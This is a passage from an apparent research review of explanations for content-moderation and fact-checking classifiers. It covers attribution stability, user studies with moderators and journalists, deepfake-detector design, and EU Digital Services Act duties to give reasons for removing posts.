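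### Small changes to the input

Changes to an image that are too small to see can alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same, which *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes as a common problem.

Suppose a photo contains two skunks and the score equals the stronger of their two signals. In the original, the signals are 1.00 and 0.99. After the user saves the photo again, they are 1.00 and 1.01.

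| Method | Original photo (score 1.00) | Saved copy (score 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero reference) | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Shapley values (zero reference) | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions switch from one skunk to the other, although the score has barely changed. The Shapley values hardly change, because they also include what each skunk would contribute alone.

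*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) traces the instability to the curvature of the score. Where the gradient changes quickly from one input to the next, the gradient map and Integrated Gradients can too, so the instability is partly a property of the model. In the example, each gradient map correctly identifies the skunk to which the score is sensitive for that input, and a steadier map would hide the switch between skunks. A user who uploads the same photo twice would still have good reason to distrust an explanation that changes.

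One response is to change the classifier, which a platform could do only by retraining it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly, made maps sparser and more stable under random noise, though sometimes still brittle. Also smoothing the network's internal feature maps made the saliency maps more coherent.

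*Pixel-level Certified Explanations* changes the explanation instead, producing maps that are guaranteed to stay the same under any alteration below a certain size. The guarantee covers only stability. A map that highlighted the centre of every photo would meet it without showing what the classifier used.

These changes can happen by accident, but whoever controls a model can also make its explanations misleading on purpose, as Günther and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

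## Whether explanations improve moderators' and readers' decisions

A faithful explanation does not necessarily help people decide better. Experiments with people measure speed (how long a decision takes), accuracy (how often the decision is right), trust (how much people say they believe the system) and over-reliance (how often they accept the system's output when it is wrong). An explanation can improve some of these measures and worsen others.

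Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly. Without explanations, a moderator upholds 80 of the 90 correct flags and overturns 5 of the 10 wrong ones, making 85 right decisions. With explanations, the moderator upholds 88 correct flags but overturns only 1 wrong one, making 89 right decisions. Accuracy rises, but the moderator now accepts 9 of the classifier's 10 wrong flags, up from 5. Researchers can detect this only if they include wrong outputs in the experiment and report the results for them separately.

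Most of the evidence comes from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, but 25 moderators at Snapchat and 27 journalists also took part in experiments.

### The Snapchat experiment

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked the 25 moderators to judge 2,400 English text posts each, 800 in each of three conditions:

1. The post alone.
2. The post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke.
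3. The post with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The posts and tags came from a research dataset in which people had done the tagging. Calabrese and colleagues used human tags because they wanted to know how useful correct explanations could be, and the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53 out of 100. They deliberately included some errors in the two conditions with explanations, where 80 per cent of the posts were hateful and had the right explanation, 10 per cent were hateful and had a wrong one, and 10 per cent were harmless but had an explanation of why they supposedly broke the rules.

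Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent, after adjusting for post length and each moderator's usual speed. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours.

| | Rule description | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
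| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Change in accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
| Said they used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they used them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored them | 12% | 8% |

The three moderators who were slower with tagged spans had all seen that condition first, when they may still have been getting used to the posts. The order of the conditions varied between moderators, so it doesn't explain the average saving. But the analysis assumed that tags change everyone's speed by the same amount, and they clearly didn't. The stated margin of 0.32 seconds is therefore probably too small for predicting how much time other moderators would save.

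Overall accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance here, because anyone who called every post a violation would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73 and 92 per cent, measured against crowdworkers' labels that may be less reliable than the moderators' judgement. The harmless posts are a better test, because the explanations for them supported the wrong decision. Accuracy on those posts didn't change significantly either, whether the explanations were rule descriptions or tags. The moderators also complained about some of the wrong tags.

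These tags contain more information than an attribution does, because they identify each phrase's role in breaking the rule. Calabrese and colleagues didn't test plain highlighting, so it's unclear whether moderators saved time because they could see where to look, because they could see what role each phrase played, or both. A faithful attribution could slow a moderator down if it highlighted a place name that the classifier had wrongly relied on.

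Most Snapchat moderators usually handle posts that combine text with images, but this experiment used text alone. In the skunk post, someone could tag "immigrant neighbours" as the target, but the dehumanising comparison depends on the photo. The moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context are what most often make them unsure in their normal work. A sentence might help more than a tag in those cases, though it would take longer to read.

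### BiasX and subtle posts

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested such sentences. They asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts: 10 easy, 10 subtly toxic, and 10 that looked toxic but were harmless. A toxicity classifier had misclassified the hard posts.

One group of participants saw no explanation, and another saw only the name of the group the post might be targeting. A third saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and a fourth saw explanations written by the researchers. For a toxic post, the explanation names the target and the stereotype the post implies. For a harmless one, it might read "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

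| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | Participants' accuracy with GPT-3.5 explanations | Participants' accuracy with researchers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

The explanations the researchers wrote raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts, 7.7 points on harmless ones and 4.7 points overall, compared with no explanation. These averages imply almost no change on the easy posts, which nearly everyone got right anyway.

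The benefit of GPT-3.5's sentences is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that these sentences raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, which would put participants who read them 4.8 points behind those who read the researchers' sentences. But the table shows a gap of 7.7 points between the two groups, which would mean that GPT-3.5's sentences improved accuracy little or not at all compared with no explanation.

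Wrong explanations could make readers' judgments less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8 per cent of the participants who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who had none. On another post, which implied a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 percentage points. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but readers would still need a way to recognise the remaining ones.

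About 77 per cent of participants who read GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78 per cent of those who read the researchers' explanations. Yet 40 per cent of GPT-3.5's explanations of subtly toxic posts were wrong.

The researchers' sentences also revealed the correct verdict every time, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer rather than the reason for it. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a group that saw the correct verdict without a reason.

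Unlike Snapchat's tags, all three kinds of explanation slowed people down. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Reading time explains only part of the increase, because even a one- or two-word name for the target group added about four seconds. Zhang and colleagues argue that the participants were thinking harder, which was the aim. But naming only the group didn't improve accuracy, and 56 per cent of the people shown only the name found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 per cent of those who read full sentences.

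Differences in the participants and posts could explain the difference in speed between the two experiments. Snapchat's moderators already knew the policy, and the tags pointed to words they had to read anyway. The crowdworkers had just learned the rules and were looking at posts chosen because they were hard. A platform could tag ordinary posts and use sentences to explain difficult ones, though neither study tested this combination.

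### Explanations of news classifiers

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023), Lim and Perrault tested attribution displays by asking 180 US crowdworkers to rate 12 political news items, half of them true, after seeing an automated fact-checker's verdict. One group saw only the verdict. Three groups also saw weights for the words in the item, in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention. The other two also saw social media comments or extracts from other news articles. The fact-checker's reports were mock-ups, and the three word displays used the same underlying scores.

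Participants averaged 3.49 with the SHAP display, 3.24 with the verdict alone and 3.21 with the attention display, on a scale from 1 (confident and wrong) to 4 (confident and right). The SHAP and attention displays used the same attribution scores, so the difference must come from how they presented them. The SHAP display showed whether a word counted for or against the item, while the attention display used a single colour. None of the explanations significantly changed how willing people were to share the news.

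Later work has credited this study with more than its results support. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, summarise it as finding that explanations left people's views of the news unchanged but made them over-rely on incorrect predictions. But the SHAP display changed people's ratings, and Lim and Perrault report no results for incorrect predictions. They found that ratings varied less between people with the LIME and SHAP displays, and interpret this as reliance on the explanations. However, ratings would also become more alike if more people found the right answer.

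*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to professionals. It compared explanations in tests with more than 400 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, according to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. Warren and colleagues report that free-text explanations helped the crowdworkers identify false information but didn't help the journalists. An experiment with 27 journalists could easily miss a modest benefit, so this is weak evidence that explanations are useless to them. Journalists may also have had less to gain because they already know how to check a story.

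People's opinions of the system improved more consistently than their decisions. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, found that explanations increased trust and made the system seem more useful and easier to understand. A 2025 follow-up by Schmitt and others, *Beyond Transparency*, again found that explanations seemed useful and clear but didn't consistently improve performance.

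### When readers can check the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, how certain the model was, and two source documents that participants could click to open. They deliberately included wrong verdicts for half the claims. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

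One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third group saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
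| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on whether people relied on the verdict, right or wrong, or on how much they trusted the system. Over-reliance was lowest when the explanation gave reasons for uncertainty, as Warren and colleagues had hoped. But they designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so it could have missed a small benefit.

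Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those with a written explanation opened fewer documents, perhaps because they had already learned enough from it. This would save a fact-checker time if the explanation was accurate, but the fact-checker could also miss a mistake that only the documents would reveal.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. The results fit that conclusion, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance. Choosing to do more research was also easy for participants because they didn't have to carry it out, whereas a fact-checker with a deadline would lose time by choosing it.

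The ease of opening the documents probably mattered. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28 per cent of people in earlier studies clicked the links to outside sources. Showing the evidence beside the verdict may therefore help readers more than adding another paragraph of reasons.

Explanations have shown a similarly small benefit when added to warnings on social media posts. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, found that warnings made people better at choosing true over false news to share. Adding an explanation seemed to help a little more, but the evidence was weak. People found the explained warnings somewhat more informative but didn't say they trusted them more.

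### Trust and over-reliance

Lower trust can be a good result. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) compared several versions of a fake-news assistant. Participants who saw a heatmap over the words gave the assistant the lowest average estimate of its accuracy, after discovering that it judged stories only by keywords. An assistant that works that way deserves less trust, so the heatmap was useful. Explanations didn't significantly increase how often people agreed with the assistant.

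People's reported trust in a system is also an imperfect predictor of their behavior. In the 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the system more were more likely to use its verdicts (correlation 0.43). However, they also report negative correlations within all three groups. These results are hard to reconcile because the groups didn't differ much in trust or in use of the verdicts. One set of figures may contain an error.

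Fluent but wrong explanations are a particular risk. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations appeared able to change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hate speech. The title of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness: Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) describes a similar risk. Snapchat's moderators resisted wrong explanations better, but they were professionals and saw tags or policy text instead of an argument written for the post. These studies don't establish whether experience or the type of explanation protected them.

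### Heatmaps over pictures

None of these experiments tested heatmaps on images. The closest evidence is Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, in which saliency maps made participants somewhat more wary of a classifier that relied on a shortcut. But the participants were deciding whether to recommend a classifier, which is closer to an auditor's job than a moderator's. A heatmap could make someone more doubtful of a classifier in general without helping them recognise which of its flags are wrong.

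A platform could find out by repeating the Snapchat experiment with memes. One group of moderators would see each flagged meme without a heatmap, a second would see it with the classifier's real heatmap, and a third would see it with a heatmap from a different meme. If the second group did no better than the third, the moderators would be responding to the presence of a heatmap rather than its content. The test would need many wrong flags, because only 10 per cent were wrong in the Snapchat experiment, which gave each moderator just 80 chances per condition to accept one.

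## What editors and fact-checkers need from an explanation

Fact-checkers have to convince readers that a verdict is right, so they need reasons they can verify and then publish. A classifier's flag doesn't provide those reasons, even when it is correct.

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals, who had between 2 and 12 years' experience, in June and July 2024. Three worked in Poland and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, Zimbabwe, Nigeria, India, the United States and Ireland. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked each person to talk through a claim they had recently checked, the tools they had used and what they understood about how those tools worked.

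The team coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview, so ten people were probably enough to find the main kinds of explanation fact-checkers want, but they are too few to show how common each wish is in the profession. All the interviews were in English, and the participants were volunteers.

The fact-checkers wanted much more explanation for verdicts than for suggestions of claims to check. Most didn't mind how a tool found those claims, because a bad suggestion does little harm. One Nigerian journalist used a debate-monitoring tool from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, without needing an official explanation. He thought it picked out figures and words such as "highest" and "lowest".

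### Why, how and who

Warren and colleagues divide what people need to know about a verdict into three questions: why the tool reached it, how the tool reached it, and who built and trained the tool.

On the first question, eight of the ten wanted to see the sources behind a verdict. They also wanted the tool to point to specific evidence, such as a passage in a document or a frame in a video. One Polish fact-checker asked for timestamps and screenshots of the moments when a video looks manipulated, because she doesn't always have the time or expertise to examine a whole video closely and could show those moments to her readers.

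Fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings. Automated fact-checking systems mostly use news articles, Wikipedia or earlier fact-checks. A fact-checker shown even a faithful highlight in a news article would therefore still need to find the document the article reported on.

They used "how" to mean steps they would recognise from their own work. A US journalist recalled a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow. She would rather have learned that it had searched a person's tweets from the last 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords. Fact-checkers want these steps partly because they publish their own. One described telling readers which database to open and which page to look at so they could repeat the analysis. Some avoid paid tools because readers couldn't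 use them, although this could rule out the most accurate detector.

Seven participants wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its developers had trained it on. The Nigerian journalist had found that most AI tools couldn't understand his accent, even in English. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) warns that most online detectors come with too little information about their development for journalists to evaluate the results. A detector may recognise AI-generated images but miss a face-swapped video.

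The participants disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to how the tool worked. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if the explanations were not faithful. The US journalist worried that such an explanation might describe a made-up method.

An inaccurate explanation matters most when a newsroom publishes it. If it tells readers that a detector flagged a video because the speaker's lips move oddly, when the detector was responding to compression, the newsroom has misinformed them about the detector, even if the video is fake. The lip movements could still be good evidence if a journalist has examined them, but the newsroom should present them as its own observation.

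### What a percentage leaves out

Deepfake detectors often return a verdict with a confidence score. Several participants didn't know how to read these scores, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a score of 70 per cent with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as the data coming from a scientist who had often had papers retracted.

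*What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains that if a detector rates a photo "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial", a reporter can't tell which parts someone altered or whether the changes affect the photo's meaning. The reporter might reject a genuine photo because someone had corrected its colours with AI software.

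A detector's flags can be hard to interpret even when its error rates are well documented. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fake photos and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real ones. In a test where half the photos are fake, 90 per cent of its flags are right. If a newsroom checks 1,000 photos and only 50 are fake, the detector flags 45 fakes and 95 real photos. Only 32 per cent of its flags are then right, because fakes are rarer than in the test. A newsroom seldom knows what share of its incoming photos is fake, so it can't easily convert a test result into the chance that a particular flag is right.

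A sentence could explain some kinds of doubt better than a number. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, a method that generates sentences about why a fact-checking model is uncertain. In a 2026 experiment with crowdworkers, Warren and colleagues extracted interactions between key passages, then prompted a language model to explain its uncertainty by referring to them. The explanation might be that two documents give different dates for a photo.

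This is close to what the fact-checkers asked for, but comparing passages wouldn't reveal that a scientist had a history of retractions. For that, the system would need separate information about its sources. These explanations also didn't significantly reduce over-reliance in the 2026 experiment, so fact-checkers' enthusiasm for them isn't evidence that they lead to better decisions.

### The design of DeFake

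DeFake is a video deepfake detector that researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and their partners designed for journalists. For an early study, *DeFaking Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Seng and colleagues interviewed 11 journalists, seven of them in North America. The journalists were willing to wait longer for an accurate result, and most preferred false alarms to missed fakes. However, a false alarm can discredit someone who recorded a real event.

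The editors and fact-checkers wanted to know where in a video the manipulation was and what kind it was. They also wanted context, including the video's original source and the reputation of the accounts that had shared it. One asked for tools that would let him keep doing his job, which he described as phoning people, knocking on doors and following trails.

The resulting design was more useful for answering questions about manipulation than those about context. It first showed a verdict and a "fakeness" percentage for the whole video. A more detailed screen showed the highest-scoring faces and the results of several analyses along a timeline. Sohrawardi and colleagues left out masks showing the manipulated area of each frame because producing them would have required too much computing. A journalist could therefore find a suspicious moment and face, but not the altered area. None of the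 five planned types of analysis traced where the video had come from.

### Dungeons & Deepfakes

The team then studied how journalists would use DeFake on a breaking story. Their 2024 study, "Dungeons & Deepfakes", used a role-playing format inspired by Dungeons & Dragons. South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* describes an early session in which Sohrawardi took a reporter through a scenario over Zoom to see how well the reporter would vet something that would be major news if true.

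In the full study, 24 US journalists worked through breaking-news scenarios and chose how to verify the videos, using the DeFake detector alongside ordinary methods if they wished. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, they relied first on traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and might turn to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact.

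A few journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR says this also happened when other checks were inconclusive. A detector result that contradicted other checks often made the journalists less certain, and made some suspicious of other characters in the scenario.

A detector result that matches a first impression can seem like independent confirmation when it isn't. Heavy compression can make a real face look odd to a journalist and can also mislead a detector, so both may be wrong for the same reason. One fact-checker in the 2024 interviews had been about 50 per cent sure that something was AI-generated, and the tool's confidence score made him surer, which he saw as a benefit. Five of the ten fact-checkers ran the same material through several tools or looked for better copies of it. Using several tools helps if they make different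 mistakes, but detectors trained on similar fakes may fail together.

Sohrawardi recommends that developers tell users which conditions a tool handles best and worst, including the effects of poor lighting and compression. This would help journalists recognise when a result that matches their first impression is weak evidence. The researchers also call for better explanations, but observing over-reliance doesn't show that explanations would have prevented it. A heatmap over a face that already looked suspicious could make a journalist even more confident in a wrong first impression.

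By the end of 2025, Sohrawardi had used the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh as well as the United States. Time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicion about a video affected how the journalists used the tool. Automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief) were common. This makes it less likely that over-reliance was peculiar to a few American participants. But these were simulations, in which a mistake couldn't damage a newsroom's reputation. Sohrawardi has also developed the game into a training platform with AI-generated scenarios, which has so far been tested only in a small pilot study.

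### What the Verification Assistant displays

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Assistant, a tool that many fact-checkers can already use. The University of Sheffield and Medialab at the news agency AFP developed it as part of a browser plug-in with more than 140,000 users. A journalist submits a link or uploads a file. The software extracts any text, images, videos and links, sends them to separate services and displays the results together.

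If the text or an image matches an earlier fact-check, the tool links to it. It also warns about websites and social media accounts that its sources list as unreliable, and gives a weaker "mention" label to those that have only appeared in a fact-check. For images, it recommends other tools to examine metadata, estimate a location or look for a C2PA record, which documents a file's origin and edits.

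These results come closest to what the ten fact-checkers wanted, because a journalist can open the link and judge the evidence. But a new false claim may have no earlier fact-check.

The tool also applies five kinds of text classifier. The F1 scores below, out of 100, come from tests on different datasets and languages, so they are only a rough guide to which results need the most caution.

| What the classifier looks for | What the user sees | F1 score |
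|---|---|---|
| Topic, or the angle of the story | Labels and highlighted sentences | 60 |
| Genre: reporting, opinion or satire | A label and highlighted sentences | 49 |
| 23 persuasion techniques | Highlighted sentences with the technique's name | 24 |
| Subjective language | Highlighted sentences and a gauge for the whole text | 74 to 87, depending on the language |
| Machine-generated text | Sentences in four categories and a gauge for the whole text | 85 for the best detector |

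The highlighting in the first four rows looks similar but has two meanings. For topic and genre, the tool highlights sentences with high attention scores from when the classifier labelled the whole text. A slider changes how many sentences are highlighted without changing the label. The dispute over attention is a reason to doubt that those sentences produced the label. For persuasion and subjectivity, the classifier scores individual sentences, so the highlighting shows its findings. A journalist can read a highlighted sentence and decide whether it uses the named persuasion technique, although an F1 score of 24 means the classifier makes many mistakes.

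Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who gave the Assistant an average satisfaction score of 3.56 out of 5. About 61 per cent used it often or very often. The scores don't show whether the tool helped them reach correct verdicts, and people who had given up on it may have been less likely to respond. In separate sessions, fact-checkers and journalists used it to verify examples and discussed how the results had influenced them. Their comments led the team to add pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures and how to interpret its results.

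The large number of plug-in users is also weak evidence of how often journalists use the Assistant itself. Its page received 18,106 requests in 2025, or about 50 a day. About 31 per cent of user requests led to errors in extracting the content, sometimes because the link was wrong or the tool couldn't access the page. Those users would benefit more from better access to websites than from better explanations.

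### Four explanations of a flood photo

Suppose a caption claims that a photo shows a flooded street in Lisbon this morning. The photo is genuine, but someone took it in Porto three years ago. A classifier flags the post as misleading, and a fact-checker receives four explanations:

- A heatmap highlights a shop sign.
- A modality share attributes most of the score to the combination of photo and caption.
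- A counterfactual edit changes "Lisbon" to "Porto", and the classifier no longer flags the post.
- A sentence explains that the shop is in Porto and that a news site published the photo three years ago.

The first three can help direct the investigation. The fact-checker could look up the shop, search for older copies of the photo before testing it for manipulation, and consider Porto as a possible location. But none of the first three is evidence that the street is in Porto, because the classifier might just have learned that captions about floods in Lisbon are often misleading.

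The sentence would be enough if it were true and linked to the earlier article. But a language model can produce such a sentence without having found an article, so the fact-checker still needs to open the source.

| What fact-checkers want | Heatmap | Modality share | Counterfactual edit | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this verdict? | Partly: where to look | Partly: whether to start with the photo, the caption or the pairing | Partly: one change that alters the verdict | Yes, if the stated reason passes a test |
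| Evidence for readers | Only if a person can see a flaw in the marked area | No | No, though it can demonstrate how the tool behaves | Only through sources it cites |
| How did the tool get there, in steps readers can repeat? | No | No | The edit only, if readers can use the same tool | Yes, if it reports a real record of the search |
| Reasons for uncertainty | No | No | Partly: a trivial edit that changes the verdict is a warning | Yes, if it identifies a real conflict or gap |
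| Who built and trained it? | No | No | No | Only by quoting the developer's documentation |

A marked region in a video frame has the same limits as the shop sign. If the mark is over a speaker's mouth, a journalist can watch that second again and perhaps show it to readers. The mark doesn't reveal who recorded the video, where it first appeared or whether the speaker was in that place on that day. In the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), Matthew Wright of the DeFake team recommends starting with the context, then looking for other recordings and asking the person depicted, and only then analysing the media itself.

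A visual counterfactual edit also needs careful labelling. The web tool *LayLens* (2025), whose intended users include journalists, gives simple reasons why an image may be fake and generates a picture of what the authentic image might have looked like. This could help a reader see what someone may have changed. But the reconstruction is synthetic, so a newsroom can't treat it as the original. It also doesn't explain the detector's decision unless someone runs the detector on it and the verdict changes.

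Fact-checkers need one explanation for their own work and another for publication, and written explanations can be adapted to each. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) requires entrants to produce a detailed explanation for technical users and a simpler one for the public. It scores the explanations on similarity in meaning to a reference text, simplicity and grounding in the evidence, and also scores whether the real-or-fake label is right. Grounding is important because a simple explanation that matches the reference text may still describe a flaw that isn't in the image. Even with a well-grounded description of a distorted shadow, the fact-checker would still have to find out where the image came from.

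Most of the remaining needs can be met by keeping records. A tool that searches for evidence can save its queries, the pages it opened and the dates. Its developer can publish the sources and languages of the training data, the tool's known weaknesses and the date of its last update. An attribution method can't recover this information from a score.

The table compares explanations with what fact-checkers asked for, which may not be what would improve their work. Free-text explanations, for example, did not clearly help the 27 journalists in the earlier experiment. People may also ask for explanations that resemble their current routine because they haven't tried anything else.

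Editors must also remain responsible for what they publish. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, argue from a review of 209 records that newsrooms can gradually hand over editorial judgement to language models without ever making it a policy, and they list "pseudo-transparency" among the causes. A polished explanation could contribute to this handover if an editor approved a verdict because the reasons read well. An editor who has opened the earlier article and compared the two photos can defend the verdict without relying on the tool.

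## What the law requires platforms to explain

A platform that removes a user's post in the EU must usually tell the user why. But no EU or UK law on content moderation requires it to provide a heatmap, Shapley values or any other attribution. Users are entitled to reasons they can understand and dispute. An attribution can at most help the platform check that the reasons it gives are true.

### What a statement of reasons contains

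The main duty is in Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024. It covers any service that stores content for its users, whatever the service's size. The service must send a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a post, stops payments, or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its own rules. The statement has to give:

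1. the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
2. the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it
3. any use of automation to detect the post or make the decision
4. the law or platform rule the post is supposed to have broken, and why the post breaks it
5. the ways to challenge the decision.

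The duty doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, if an authority ordered the removal, or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising.

The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. In a complaint against Facebook, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argues that this requires enough factual detail to identify the specific content at issue. This is a complainant's reading, but it fits the rule's purpose. If the platform says only "This post breaks our hate speech policy", the skunk post's author can't tell whether it objected to the word "immigrant", the photo or the comparison, and so can't know what to argue against.

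### A notice for the skunk post

Suppose a platform's classifier detected the post and removed it without human review. A short statement of reasons could read:

> On 7 October 2026 we removed your post from our service in all EU countries. The removal is permanent unless you appeal successfully. The post was a photo of a skunk with the caption "Love the way our immigrant neighbours smell today". It breaks our hate speech rule, which bans comparing people to animals because of their immigration status. The caption mentions how immigrants smell and the photo shows an animal known for its foul smell, so together they liken immigrants to that animal. We used an automated system to detect the post and to decide on its removal. No other user reported it. You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body or to court.

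The notice doesn't mention a probability, a threshold or an attribution, and Article 17 doesn't require any of them.

The second paragraph is the hardest to write truthfully. It explains the meme well, but nobody at the platform looked at the meme before the removal. If the classifier reacted only to the word "immigrant", the paragraph gives a good reason for removing the post, but not the actual one. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts "relied on in taking the decision", so a platform that automates its decisions should check that its standard explanations match what its classifier uses.

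Scoring the post with its photo and caption replaced, as in the earlier example, would help with that check. A large interaction would support the word "together" if it stayed large with several different replacements.

| Part of the notice | What an attribution could support | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, countries and duration | Nothing | The enforcement record |
| Facts and circumstances | Which words or image regions affected the score | Whether someone reported the post |
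| Use of automation | Nothing | Whether software or a person made the decision |
| Rule and reason | Whether the score depended on the photo, the caption or both | The choice of rule, or an argument that the post breaks it |
| Ways to appeal | Nothing | The procedures and deadlines |

The platform could add a counterfactual edit, such as "Our system would not have flagged this caption if the photo had shown roses". Some users would find that more useful than a heatmap. But they might read it as permission to post the new version, which a moderator could still remove, so the platform would have to explain in the notice that the example describes only how its automated system would respond.

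### Appeals and the people who supervise them

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform about a restriction. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are generally exempt.

This wording seems to allow a language model to read an appeal and recommend an outcome, as long as a qualified person supervises the decision, but it doesn't allow the model to reject the appeal by itself. For appeals by EU users, the law therefore limits Meta's plan to have language models take over most human review of some kinds of content.

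Article 20 gives neither the user nor the reviewer a right to see an attribution. A reviewer would often learn more from the post's context, such as whether its author was quoting the meme to criticise it. The classifier may not have received that context, in which case an attribution of its score can't include it.

### Accuracy and error rates

Article 15 requires regular public reports on content moderation. A platform that uses automation must describe it, state its purpose, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. The reports describe the system as a whole, so a user can't learn from them why the platform removed a particular post.

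Article 15 itself doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use, and the choice greatly affects the reported figure. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. It removes 150 posts, 120 of them correctly, and misses the other 80 hateful ones. Users then appeal some of the removals, and the platform restores 12 posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all posts | (30 + 80) / 10,000 | 1.1% |
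| Wrong removals among all removals | 30 / 150 | 20% |
| Hateful posts missed | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 12 / 150 | 8% |

All four figures are correct, but the second is the most relevant to a user whose post was removed. The reversal rate is the easiest to collect because it needs no separate check of the classifier's decisions. It understates the error rate here because the users affected by the other 18 wrong removals either didn't appeal or lost their appeals.

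The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language, which could reveal the weakness outside English that Meta's employees described. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, these platforms publish reports twice a year, and a regulation in force since July 2025 standardises the format, content and reporting periods. A common format makes reports easier to compare if platforms also check their classifiers on comparable samples of posts.

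### The Transparency Database

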